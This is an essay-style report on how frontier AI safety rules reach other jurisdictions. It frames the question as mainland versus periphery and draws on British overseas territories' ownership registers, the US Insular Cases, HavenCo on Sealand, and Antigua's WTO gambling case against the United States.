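# Mainland and periphery in frontier AI: whose safety rules reach everyone else

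## What mainland and periphery mean, and how to tell who sets the rules

A mainland is the main part of a country or continent, as opposed to the islands around it. In many empires, the mainland also made the laws for the islands and detached territories. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI of the day, has a similar divide. A handful of companies, most of them American and the rest Chinese, build the strongest models, and nearly everybody else uses them. Governments and companies now write safety rules for those models, covering testing, accident reporting and who may have access. Some of these rules change what people do on the other side of the world, while others reach no further than their home country, if that far. It is not obvious that the distinction between mainland and periphery explains the difference.

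### Mainland, metropole, exclave

"Mainland" is a relative word. People in Tasmania use it to mean Australia, while people on Flinders Island, off Tasmania's coast, use it to mean Tasmania. Its meaning can also be political. "Mainland China" usually means everything Beijing governs apart from Hong Kong and Macau, so it includes the island of Hainan but not Kowloon, which is part of Hong Kong but on the continent.

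A metropole is the home territory of an empire, which makes laws for its colonies. It can extend beyond the mainland, as Portugal's did to the Atlantic islands of the Azores and Madeira. "Heartland" is a looser term for the opposite of a periphery and has no legal meaning. An exclave is a part of a territory cut off from the rest and surrounded by others. Point Roberts, a corner of Washington state, comes close. Americans can drive there only through Canada, so it was effectively cut off by land when the border closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. By extension, a site abroad that a company runs under its home country's rules is also an exclave.

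From the 1950s, John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued that much of British influence ran through capital and trade in places Britain never governed, an "informal empire" that spared it the cost of soldiers. Historians had previously described a one-way chain of command, in which London sent orders to the periphery and little came back. The argument matters for AI because most of the governments and companies that write AI rules do not govern the foreigners those rules affect, so "mainland" and "periphery" cannot just be words for places.

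Here, "mainland" refers only to places, while "core" and "periphery" describe positions. A core is a government or developer whose rule changes the conduct of others who had no say in it. The periphery consists of those who must adjust to a core's rule and cannot make the core adjust to theirs. Like "mainland", both terms are relative, so a government or firm can be core for one rule and periphery for another.

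### Who builds the strongest models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" in roughly this sense. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so several American laws instead use the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

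A threshold based on the number of operations used in training can miss a strong model that needed relatively few. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, though it marks the figure as speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released six months later, is 5.8 × 10²⁴, about a seventeenth of California's threshold. The two models score about the same on Epoch's capability index.

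In December 2026 three American companies lead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking from a company that tests models, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Epoch's index has the same two models at the top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. In the United States, Meta, xAI and Amazon also train large models, and in China Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai do so. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the 10²⁶ line. (Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its head office in London, which makes "American" a statement about who owns it.)

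The models at the top of these rankings are closed, which means customers can send them requests but cannot download them. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a closed model on public sale had reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The figure depends a good deal on the date chosen. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and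 it grew to 93 because no stronger open model came out in the following month. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months for early 2026.

The gap looks somewhat wider for hacking skills, which worry governments more than most other skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute estimated four to seven months. All of these comparisons probably understate the gap, since developers may have had stronger models in house for some time before selling them.

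### Two meanings of "core"

Where companies build frontier models and whose rules bind them are separate questions, though people who write about AI often conflate them. None of the leading developers has its headquarters in the European Union, yet the EU's AI Act puts duties on American and Chinese companies that want European customers. The EU is therefore core for rules but not for building. Schwab and colleagues call such jurisdictions "AI middle powers" because they host no frontier developer but have enough weight as markets or rule-makers to matter. Conversely, a government could host every leading developer and leave the safety rules to the companies.

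Governments and companies also hold different kinds of power. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that states still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves, while a small number of companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Those company decisions can work much like law. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, is available to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for biomedical or security work have to apply. A laboratory abroad that needs Mythos must therefore meet Anthropic's conditions even if its own parliament disagrees with them, which makes Anthropic the mainland and the laboratory the periphery on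 that rule.

### Five ways a rule travels

The best-known account of how rules cross borders is *The Brussels Effect*, by the law professor Anu Bradford (2012). Bradford argued that the EU spreads its standards abroad through markets, without using international institutions or asking other nations to cooperate. According to Columbia Law School's short account of the article, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford contrasted this with two other routes, in which governments agree on a common rule or one government forces it on the others with sanctions or the threat of them.

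The phrase has since stretched to cover nearly any European influence on foreign law. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four things that go by the name: European laws that apply directly to people outside the EU, foreign legislatures that imitate European laws, companies that follow European rules worldwide of their own accord, and international agreements that absorb European standards. These distinctions are helpful but they start from Brussels, and the cases to come include colonies, computer chips and company policies. Five routes cover them:

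1. Command over a dependent territory. The metropole legislates, the territory has no vote on the law, and courts or officials enforce it there.
2. Access to a market. A government makes compliance the price of selling to its residents, wherever the seller happens to be. European laws that apply directly to foreign companies mostly get their force this way.
3. Control of supply. Whoever controls something that others need, such as an advanced chip or a frontier model, attaches conditions to handing it over. The usual legal tool is export control, a requirement to get a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreigners.
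4. Copying by other legislatures. A parliament writes another jurisdiction's rule into its own law.
5. Copying between companies. One developer adopts a safety policy and its rivals adopt something like it, with no law requiring any of them to.

Market access and control of supply both let a government set terms for foreigners, but they put pressure on different people. If a company dislikes a market rule, it can give up the customers, while a buyer who dislikes a supply rule has to find another supplier. A buyer whom an American company turns away can download an open-weight Chinese model about three months behind the best model, which is good enough for many purposes. The refusal would matter far more if the gap were three years.

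The list omits treaties because a state that negotiates and signs one had a say in the rule, so it is not periphery in the sense used here. When a country writes into its law a treaty that others drafted without it, that is closer to copying by a legislature.

### When one market's rules spread to others

Market access explains why a company obeys European law in Europe, but not why it would also follow European law in Brazil. Bradford's theory tries to explain when that happens. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gave five conditions and said a jurisdiction must meet all of them.

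The jurisdiction must have a consumer market too large for companies to give up. It needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and powers to turn market size into enforceable rules. It must also want strict standards. Bradford thought the United States had the market and the institutions but had lacked the will since about 1990. The rules must aim at targets that cannot move away, such as consumers. Capital can leave for another country when rules become burdensome, but a company that wants a country's consumers has to accept the rules where they live. Finally, the company's product or conduct must be indivisible, so that the company benefits from following one standard everywhere.

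The theory depends mainly on indivisibility, as Bradford says, and indivisibility has several causes. It can be legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete in one country and leave undone in another. It can be technical, when engineers cannot easily separate the service for one market from the service for the rest. It can be economic, when separation is possible but the savings from making one thing at scale are too great to give up. And some firms keep a single standard because they do not want customers elsewhere to learn that Europeans get better protection.

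*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) restates the mechanism as two decisions by a company facing a new and stricter European rule. The company first decides whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too or keep a separate version for other markets. The absolute size of the European market determines whether staying is worthwhile, while its size relative to the company's other markets affects whether a separate version is worthwhile.

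Suppose a company could earn an extra €6 million a year by selling a laxer version of its product outside Europe, but the separate engineering would cost €10 million a year. The company would sell only the European version, and customers in Canada would get it although no Canadian law requires it. This is de facto diffusion, in which companies apply one jurisdiction's rule elsewhere without being required to. If the two figures were reversed, the company would keep both versions and follow the rule only in Europe.

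De jure diffusion occurs when other legislatures copy the rule into their own law. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for it. A government may use the foreign law as a blueprint because it looks well made. The EU may promote its rules in international bodies, or make trade depend on them. Finally, de facto diffusion may lead to de jure diffusion, because a multinational that already meets the European standard everywhere has reason to lobby for a local law that imposes the same costs on its local competitors. This last channel fits a good deal of American and Californian regulation, but Siegmann and Anderljung could find only one European rule for which anyone had demonstrated it, an environmental management and auditing scheme.

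How well this carries over to AI depends largely on divisibility, and experts disagree about how divisible AI compliance is. Schwab and colleagues report an argument by Christoph (2026) that it divides easily, because the trained model, which is the expensive part, can be the same in every country while the paperwork differs. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may mean changing the model itself. Schwab and colleagues also cite Iradukunda (2025), who thinks the EU's safety measures for the largest models already apply to the model itself, which would make separate versions too expensive.

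Anthropic's two names for one model suggest a position somewhere in between. A developer can evidently put different safeguards around the same trained model for different customers, and so presumably for different countries. But training the model twice would be expensive. Rules about training will therefore probably spread further than rules about safeguards added afterwards, and rules about documents will probably spread least.

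Bradford's conditions also leave out control of supply, because they concern only power over sellers. A government can control supply without a large population of consumers or an indivisible product. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" in AI was unlikely because the United States would probably not pass stricter laws than the EU. That inference is sensible for rules that spread through consumer markets, but it doesn't apply to a government whose companies make the chips and models that others want to buy.

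### Four questions for every case

Each case below is examined using the same four questions. They are a working test devised for this report, not an established method, and are meant to keep a rule's effects separate from its author's reputation.

1. Who wrote the rule? The answer may be a parliament, an official or a company, and it may differ from the body that announced it.
2. What made the rule bind outside its home? The answer should be one or more of the five routes. If none of them fits, the rule probably did not bind.
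3. Who changed their conduct because of it? Without an answer to this question, nobody is a core, however grand the law.
4. Where did it stop? A rule may run out at a border, at a court that will not enforce it, at a customer with another supplier, or at a file that people have already copied.

The question about conduct is the hardest to answer. A copied law is poor evidence by itself that conduct changed. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, as Siegmann and Anderljung recount, but the directive had led to little litigation even in the EU, so the copies may have changed little in practice. It is also difficult to tell, as Siegmann and Anderljung concede, whether two governments passed similar laws because one imitated the other or because both faced the same problem at about the same time. The best evidence is a company or an official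 who did something different after the rule arrived and had no other reason to, and without such evidence the label "core" is a guess.

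## Britain and its overseas territories, from 1865 to company registers

Command over a dependent territory is the oldest of the five routes and looks like the strongest. Britain is a good test case because Parliament set out in 1865 exactly when its laws overrode a colony's, and Britain still has much the same power over its overseas territories, from Bermuda to the Falkland Islands.

### When a colonial law gave way

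The Colonial Laws Validity Act arose from a dispute with Benjamin Boothby, a judge of the Supreme Court of South Australia. He held that English statutes applied in the colony by paramount force, so any colonial law that contradicted English law was invalid. This led to a constitutional impasse of nearly ten years, according to SA History Hub's *Colonial Laws Validity Act*. Arthur Berriedale Keith writes in his 1912 treatise on imperial law, *Responsible Government in the Dominions*, that Boothby even denied that the colony's parliament could create judges or establish a court. In 1864 the British government's law officers advised that an Act should remove the doubts about colonial laws, some of which Keith thought needless, and the British Parliament passed it in June 1865.

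Under the Act, a judge who had to decide whether a colonial law was valid took three steps:

1. Find an Act of Parliament that extended to that colony. By the 1865 Act's own definition, an Act extended to a colony only through "express words" or "necessary intendment". It had to name the colony (or colonies in general), or else make no sense without including it. Orders and regulations under such an Act also counted.
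2. Check whether the colonial law conflicted with it.
3. If so, disregard the conflicting part. The colonial law was void "to the extent of such repugnancy, but not otherwise".

Suppose a colony passed a harbour law with ten sections, one of which let captains sail without a certificate that a British shipping Act required throughout the empire. A judge would strike out that section and apply the other nine. If the British Act covered only ports in Britain, all ten would stand. Under section 3 of the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, conflict with other English law, such as judge-made common law, no longer made a colonial law invalid.

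The Act therefore gave colonial parliaments a good deal of freedom, but Parliament in London could withdraw it simply by naming a colony in a new Act. The colonists had no vote in that Parliament.

By the 1920s, Canada had abolished criminal appeals to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from the empire. In *Nadan v The King* (1926), the Privy Council held the ban invalid, partly because it conflicted with British Acts of 1833 and 1844 that extended to Canada.

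The Statute of Westminster 1931 ended this arrangement for the Dominions, the self-governing countries of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, the Irish Free State and Newfoundland. The 1865 Act no longer applied to new laws made by a Dominion's parliament, which could also repeal British Acts that were part of the Dominion's law. No future British Act would extend to a Dominion unless the Act declared that the Dominion had requested and consented to it. Canada passed its ban on criminal appeals again in 1933, and this time the Privy Council upheld it, in *British Coal Corporation v The King* (1935).

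Australia adopted the main sections of the Statute of Westminster only in 1942 and New Zealand in 1947, while Newfoundland never did. The Australian states, unlike the federal parliament, stayed under the old rule until the Australia Act 1986, one of several later exceptions listed in the official annotations to the 1865 Act. The Statute of Westminster did not change the position of the colonies. Most of them left the hierarchy by becoming independent, and today's overseas territories are those that remained.

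### Oranges from Puerto Rico

In Britain the question was which Acts of Parliament applied in a colony. The United States had a written constitution that limited Congress, so American courts had to decide whether those limits still applied when Congress legislated for overseas territories.

Spain ceded Puerto Rico to the United States after the war of 1898. In 1900 Congress set a duty on goods moving between the island and the mainland at 15 per cent of the rate for foreign goods. Samuel Downes, who had shipped oranges from San Juan to New York, paid $659.35 in duty and sued to get it back. The Constitution requires duties to be uniform "throughout the United States", but there was no duty on oranges from Florida.

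The Supreme Court ruled for the government in *Downes v. Bidwell* (1901), by five votes to four. The five justices could not agree on a reason, but Justice Edward White's later prevailed. He argued that the Constitution applied in full only in territories that Congress had "incorporated" into the United States. Elsewhere only certain fundamental limits bound Congress, and these did not include the requirement that duties be uniform. Puerto Rico was, in White's phrase, "foreign to the United States in a domestic sense". Justice Henry Brown, who announced the judgment, also gave a cruder reason. He doubted that Congress could immediately govern "alien races" on Anglo-Saxon principles.

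On the same day, in *De Lima v. Bidwell*, the Court held that Puerto Rico was not a foreign country under the ordinary tariff law. Under the two rulings, Congress could govern the island as American territory, but the island's people could not invoke the uniformity clause against Congress.

The duties ended within months, once Puerto Rico had its own tax system, but the doctrine of these *Insular Cases* lasted much longer. In *Balzac v. Porto Rico* (1922) the Court held that the constitutional right to a jury trial did not apply on the island, although Congress had made Puerto Ricans citizens five years earlier. In 2022 Justice Neil Gorsuch urged the Court to overrule the *Insular Cases*.

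Historians disagree about what was new in the Insular Cases. Christina Duffy Burnett argued in *Untied States* (2005) that Congress had long had fairly broad power over its territories, and that the new element was the power to give one up later, as the United States did with the Philippines in 1946. On either reading, a mainland can govern a territory without extending its own protections there. Britain did the same without a doctrine, since Parliament chose, Act by Act, what to extend.

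### The order that ministers never made

The best modern test of Britain's power over its territories concerns company ownership. In 2014 David Cameron wrote to the overseas territories recommending public registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control companies. Britain opened its own register to the public in 2016, but that year the territories with financial centres agreed only to answer questions from British law enforcement, within 24 hours or, in urgent cases, one hour. British agencies made 296 requests in the first 18 months of these arrangements, which also covered Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, according to the UK government progress note *Overseas Territories* (2020).

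Two backbench MPs, Margaret Hodge (Labour) and Andrew Mitchell (Conservative), wanted the registers open to everyone. In a debate on 1 May 2018, Mitchell argued that closed registers served the police, but that journalists and charities needed open ones to piece together information, as they had with the leaked Panama and Paradise papers (Parallel Parliament, *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Bill Debate*, 2018). Opponents replied that companies would move to Delaware or Panama. One MP objected that Parliament had solemnly given the Cayman Islands charge of their own financial affairs.

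The government shared some of these doubts. Its minister, Alan Duncan, had warned in February that legislating directly would overrule the territories' legislatures and could look like disenfranchising their voters (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Alan Duncan contributions to the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act*, 2018). But the government had no majority, and in May it let the amendment through without a vote.

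The amendment became section 51 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, and it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Ministers had to help the territories set up public registers. By 31 December 2020 they also had to draft an Order in Council, a kind of law that the monarch makes on ministers' advice, requiring any territory without a public register to introduce one. The section did not oblige ministers to make the order, and if they did, it would lapse unless both Houses approved it within 28 days.

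In a 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Transparency*, 2025), Mitchell complained that the Foreign Office had read the measure as a duty to draft the order first and impose it later, which gave the territories an extra year. But Mitchell's clause required ministers only to draft the order, not to make it.

The UK government published its draft *Overseas Territories (Publicly Accessible Registers of Beneficial Ownership of Companies) Order* in December 2020. It would have made each territory publish every beneficial owner's name, nationality, country of residence, and month and year of birth. Anyone with more than a quarter of a company would have counted as a beneficial owner, and a territory could set a lower threshold. But all the inhabited territories had already promised public registers, the British Virgin Islands last, so ministers decided that the order was "not necessary".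 They expected the registers to be in place by the end of 2023.

Only Gibraltar's register was open when that deadline passed. In November 2023 ministers were still keeping the order "under review" (Bernews, *UK Parliament*, 2023). The next month Hodge moved a Commons motion urging ministers to use the order if the territories missed the deadline (UK Parliament, *Beneficial Ownership Registers*, 2023).

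In 2022 the European Union's top court gave the territories a better argument by ruling that unrestricted public access to such registers interfered disproportionately with privacy. The ruling did not bind the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, but in November 2024 they and three other territories promised only "legitimate interest" access, under which applicants must show a good reason to look, such as investigating financial crime. Sovereign Group's *UK Overseas Territories commit to implement Accessible Registers of Beneficial Ownership* quotes their timetable, which called for laws by April 2025 and working systems by June.

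Two of the five met the June date, according to the UK government's *UK and Overseas Territories Joint Ministerial Council 2025 communique* (2025). The British Virgin Islands postponed theirs until April 2026, and a minister called the delay "disappointing" in Parallel Parliament's *Beneficial Ownership Registers* (2025). The table shows the position in late November 2026. It draws mainly on that communiqué and the Jamaica Gleaner's *UK reaffirms defence commitment to C’bean territories* (2026), with Montserrat's starting year taken from VinciWorks' *Transparency in the British Overseas Territories*.

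| Territory | Access to the register |
|---|---|
| Gibraltar | Public since 2020 |
| Montserrat | Public since 2024 |
| St Helena, Ascension and Tristan da Cunha | Public since June 2025 |
| Falkland Islands | Promised a public register by summer 2026; not among those with one in November |
| Cayman Islands | Restricted since February 2025, later widened |
| Turks and Caicos Islands | Restricted since June 2025 |
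| Anguilla | Restricted, introduced in the past year |
| British Virgin Islands | Restricted, introduced in the past year |
| Bermuda | Has passed a law for restricted access |

TaxWatch's *The transparency registers that weren't* reports that one territory lets journalists and researchers see some ownership data but forbids them to pass it on, with a fine of $25,000. This access is of little use to journalists because they cannot publish the names they find.

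### Why Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man escaped

Section 51 leaves out the Crown dependencies, though they sell much the same services. These islands belong to the Crown but were never colonies, and by convention Parliament does not legislate on their domestic affairs without their consent. Helen Goodman, speaking for Labour in the same 2018 debate, proposed a clause to include them but did not press it to a vote. Mitchell called their exclusion a concession and attributed it to their "different governance structure".

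It is doubtful that the law required that concession. A royal commission concluded in 1973 that Parliament could legislate for the islands without their consent in the last resort, and the campaigning blog Tax Research UK argued in *Beneficial ownership for the Overseas Territories is just the start* (2018) that MPs had been misled on this point. Jersey's chief minister flatly denied in the island's parliament, the States Assembly (2023), that Westminster could legislate for Jersey in this area. Leaving the islands out was easier because the law was disputed and the government was already reluctant to coerce the territories.

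All three promised public access in 2019 anyway, then cited the European ruling as a reason to pause their plans. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026) found that by July 2026 none had even restricted access in force. Guernsey Press' *P&R agrees move for more transparency about owners* (2026) reports that Guernsey plans restricted access for later in 2027, at first only for applicants from Britain and the other Crown dependencies. The islands are behind most of the territories, so the threat of an order probably had some effect on the territories.

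### Why full authority was not enough

Britain had all the legal power it needed over the territories themselves. Parliament could legislate for them, and the Privy Council was still their final court. They also relied on Britain for defence. In November 2026 ministers and territory leaders agreed that the territories were "part of the homeland" for security purposes, with £18 million to strengthen them, according to *UK-Overseas Territories* (2026), a communiqué from the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry.

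Ministers had used the power before. They abolished the death penalty for murder in the Caribbean territories in 1991, and legalised sex between men there in 2000. In 2004 they barred the Chagos Islanders from returning to their islands in the Indian Ocean, and the House of Lords upheld that order in 2008 by three votes to two.

None of those orders threatened a territory's main source of income. The British Virgin Islands have the largest company register of any overseas territory, and their public finances depend heavily on it, according to Transparency International UK's *Overseas Territories miss another critical deadline*. Bradford's theory of market power requires targets that cannot move away, and companies can easily move their registration. The fear that they would leave may be overdone, since Gibraltar noticed no economic harm from its public register, according to a written statement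 to the UK Parliament. But Gibraltar depends less on company registration than the British Virgin Islands do. If the islands' revenue collapsed, Britain would presumably have to help, which gives ministers their own reason to hold back from imposing a public register.

Access to markets has sometimes worked faster than direct orders. Gibraltar had promised to have its public register in place under an EU directive a year before the British deadline. Kenneth Clarke, a former chancellor, recalled in the 2018 debate that raising Gibraltar's financial standards had once taken both the prospect of access to EU markets and a hint that Britain might use its powers.

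The EU put the Cayman Islands on its tax blacklist in February 2020 over defects in their laws. It had no power to legislate for the islands, yet by October they had fixed the defects and come off the list. The EU's demand was easier to meet than Britain's, because the fixes were technical, while a public register would remove the secrecy that some customers pay for.

Of the six territories that the British government counted in 2020 as having financial centres, only Gibraltar has a public register, and the EU deserves much of the credit for it. Montserrat and St Helena are better evidence of British influence, but they are small, depend on British aid and had little offshore business to lose. The other five financial centres changed their laws, probably partly because of British pressure, but not in the way Parliament had wanted.

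Britain also changed its position, and ministers who had expected public registers by 2023 now accept less. In a written answer of 30 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cayman Islands*, 2026), the minister Uma Kumaran said fully public registers remained the "ultimate objective" but called restricted access "an acceptable step" towards them. The more immediate demand was for British authorities to have direct access to the registers that remain closed to the public. On this rule, five territories with no vote at Westminster made Britain adjust to them, mostly by waiting, which a periphery as defined here cannot do.

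## Servers beyond the mainland's law: HavenCo on Sealand and Antigua's gambling sites

The fear that companies would register elsewhere helped the British Virgin Islands hold out against Britain. In the 1990s many people expected the internet to make every business that easy to move, because a website can run from a server in one country and serve customers in all the others. HavenCo, an American start-up, relied on this when it put servers on a disused sea fort off the English coast. So did Antigua and Barbuda, an independent Caribbean state, when it licensed gambling sites that took bets from Americans.

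### Two views of law on the internet

Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argued that worldwide computer networks undermined both the feasibility and the legitimacy of laws based on territory. One of their reasons was that people online get no notice that different rules apply, whereas travellers crossing a land border usually pass signposts. They also thought that what people do online has little connection with any physical place. They still wanted the internet to have law, but expected its users to develop their own rules on property and disputes, and hoped that governments would learn to defer to these rules.

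In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Jack Goldsmith called such writers "regulation skeptics" and disagreed with them. He gave a fuller reply in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), written with Tim Wu. Its main argument, according to a review by Movius (2007), is that national governments keep control through coercion and local intermediaries. An intermediary is a company that stands between a website and its users, such as a bank, an internet provider or a search engine. A government that cannot punish a foreign website can still give orders to the domestic companies that the website relies on.

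A court may also have leverage over a foreign website if the owner has offices or income in the court's country. A French court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to drop auctions of Nazi memorabilia that French users could see, and Yahoo gave way. It had offices in France and made good money from advertisements aimed at French users, as Grimmelmann recounts in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012).

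### What HavenCo promised

Sealand is a platform on two concrete legs, seven miles off the English coast, which Britain built for anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a principality. In 1968 a British court acquitted Bates of firearms charges because the fort stood outside territorial waters, which were then three miles wide. The judge held that Parliament could choose to punish a British subject for a gun crime in Istanbul or Buenos Aires, but had not done so in the firearms Act. This reasoning was closer to the 1865 test for colonies than to the recognition of independence that Sealand's supporters see in the judgment. In 1987 Britain extended its waters to twelve miles, which took in the fort.

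HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met in 1998 on Anguilla, a British overseas territory. They decided against putting their servers there because Anguilla banned pornography and gambling, and a court could close a company down. They wanted a "data haven", a place with good computers and very permissive laws. Sealand let them store almost anything except child pornography, and the founders also ruled out spam, hacking and laundering drug money. They expected their typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep its records beyond the reach of a subpoena.

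HavenCo planned to protect its servers with armed guards and keep them in rooms filled with nitrogen, so that nobody could enter without breathing gear. Cables would run to several countries, with a satellite link in reserve, so that Britain could not cut Sealand off. The business plan forecast that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year. The fallback was to accept British law and run the fort as an ordinary British hosting centre.

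### Why HavenCo failed

HavenCo opened in 2000 and, by Grimmelmann's account, had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its reputed nitrogen-filled server rooms were a myth. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and HavenCo went offline for two months when the company providing service through it went bankrupt in the dot-com crash. The whole data centre then shared a replacement satellite link that carried 128 kilobits a second, about the speed of a good home connection at the time.

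HavenCo had outside investors, but Lackey also put in personal savings and $40,000 of credit. Space on Sealand cost about ten times as much as comparable space on land, and few people had a good reason to pay the difference. Gambling sites generally had to set up a company in a country to take payments there, and then they usually rented servers there too. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks".

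Companies could not reliably hide records from courts by storing them on Sealand, because a court can order a company to produce any data it controls, wherever it is stored, and can jail executives who refuse. One HavenCo customer, which sold an unauthorised product for speeding up IBM minicomputers, later had to settle a lawsuit at home. Political speakers could instead use cheap American servers protected by American free-speech law. The Tibetan government in exile, HavenCo's only publicly confirmed client, eventually used a host in Arkansas. Professional criminals could rent servers elsewhere with stolen credit cards.

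In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed to stream films from Sealand, using legally bought DVDs and letting only one customer watch each film at a time. Sealand had signed no copyright treaty, but the Bates family refused because they feared the United States would press Britain, which would then press them. American copyright law had changed what people did on Sealand without anyone having to enforce it.

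Lackey began to withdraw, and that November Sealand agreed to take over HavenCo and start paying its debts. Lackey says the family broke the agreement within days and never repaid $220,000. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this. Lackey could hardly sue, because a foreign court that could enforce a contract against Sealand could also enforce other countries' laws there, which would have left HavenCo with nothing to sell. The company's website went offline in 2008.

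Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much, since Sealand had no independent courts to protect the company from its landlord. This is a better explanation of how the business ended than of why it was failing. HavenCo had promised its landlord large payments out of profits that never came, partly because its customers needed banks and offices on the mainland, a need that better courts on Sealand would not have removed.

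### What Antigua won

Antigua had what HavenCo lacked. It was a recognised state with paying customers, and it could take the United States to an international tribunal.

Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, a case summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). The complaint relied on the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a treaty in which each member lists the services it will open to foreign suppliers. The American list included "Other Recreational Services (except sporting)". In 2004 a WTO panel ruled that this category covered gambling, and that American laws against remote betting therefore broke the commitment.

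The WTO's Appellate Body agreed in April 2005 that the United States had promised to open its gambling market. But it also held that three federal laws against remote gambling were necessary to protect public morals or public order, which the treaty accepts as a defence if a country applies its laws without unjustified discrimination. The defence failed because another US law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that its ban applied equally to domestic and foreign firms.

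Antigua's victory was narrow, because the United States could have complied by banning remote bets on horses for everyone. It had until 3 April 2006 to comply, and in March 2007 a second panel found that it had not.

### From $3.4 billion to $21 million

Antigua then asked for permission to retaliate. WTO rules limit retaliation to the value of the trade a country has lost, so the arbitrators had to estimate what Antigua would have earned if the United States had complied. WTO's *United States* (2007), the arbitrators' decision, sets out the two sides' assumptions. Antigua assumed a fully open American market, with no government interference in payments to its sites or in their advertising, and estimated its loss at $3.443 billion a year. The United States replied that it would most likely have opened only betting on horse races.

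The arbitrators, with one dissenting, based their calculation on horse racing. They set the figure at $21 million a year, about 0.6 per cent of what Antigua requested.

The award limits Antigua's right to suspend its obligations to protect American intellectual property to a value of $21 million a year. The United States does not owe Antigua this sum in cash. Antigua could, for instance, let local businesses copy American films and software without paying, up to that limit. It still needed the WTO's formal permission, which it later received, as CARICOM's *Antigua takes its case against United State to WTO again* reports.

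Antigua appears never to have used the permission and has instead tried to negotiate a settlement. In USTR's *Joint Press Statement* (2015), both governments promised to reach a final settlement "as expeditiously as possible". Three years later, the prime minister, Gaston Browne, complained to the United Nations that the WTO could not enforce its rulings and that the American economy was 20,000 times larger than Antigua's, according to WIC News' *Browne* (2018). At a WTO meeting in 2023, the United States said it was ready to work on a solution if the effort was genuine (Antigua.news, 2023). In January 2025, Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025) reported that the government was losing hope. In August 2026, Wilkinson's *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (2026) reported that Washington was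 still refusing to pay.

Caribbean Life's *Antigua says the US will never repay it* reports that Antiguan officials put the total owed at about $500 million. The award would support only $378 million, or $21 million a year for eighteen years. In the same article, the prime minister's chief of staff calls the United States Antigua's most important trading partner. The trade relationship is probably why Antigua has held back from copying American films.

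### The law on payments

While the case was going on, Congress found a way to act against foreign gambling sites without catching their owners. Jay Cohen, an American who helped found a betting site in Antigua, had already returned to New York to fight charges and been sentenced to 21 months in prison. But prosecution worked only on people who came within reach of an American court.

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of October 2006 made it a crime for a gambling business to accept card payments, bank transfers or cheques for bets that were illegal under federal or state law. It also told the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules requiring payment firms to identify and block such transactions. Card networks already labelled merchants by type of business, so an American bank could refuse a payment marked as online gambling wherever the website's servers were.

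Some companies stopped taking real-money bets from Americans without waiting for the detailed rules. PartyGaming, a leading online poker company, did so that same month, although it was run from Gibraltar and earned most of its revenue from American customers. Others kept taking American bets and had to get the payments past the banks. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of three large poker sites with offences including bank fraud, alleging that they had disguised the payments as purchases of things like jewellery and golf balls.

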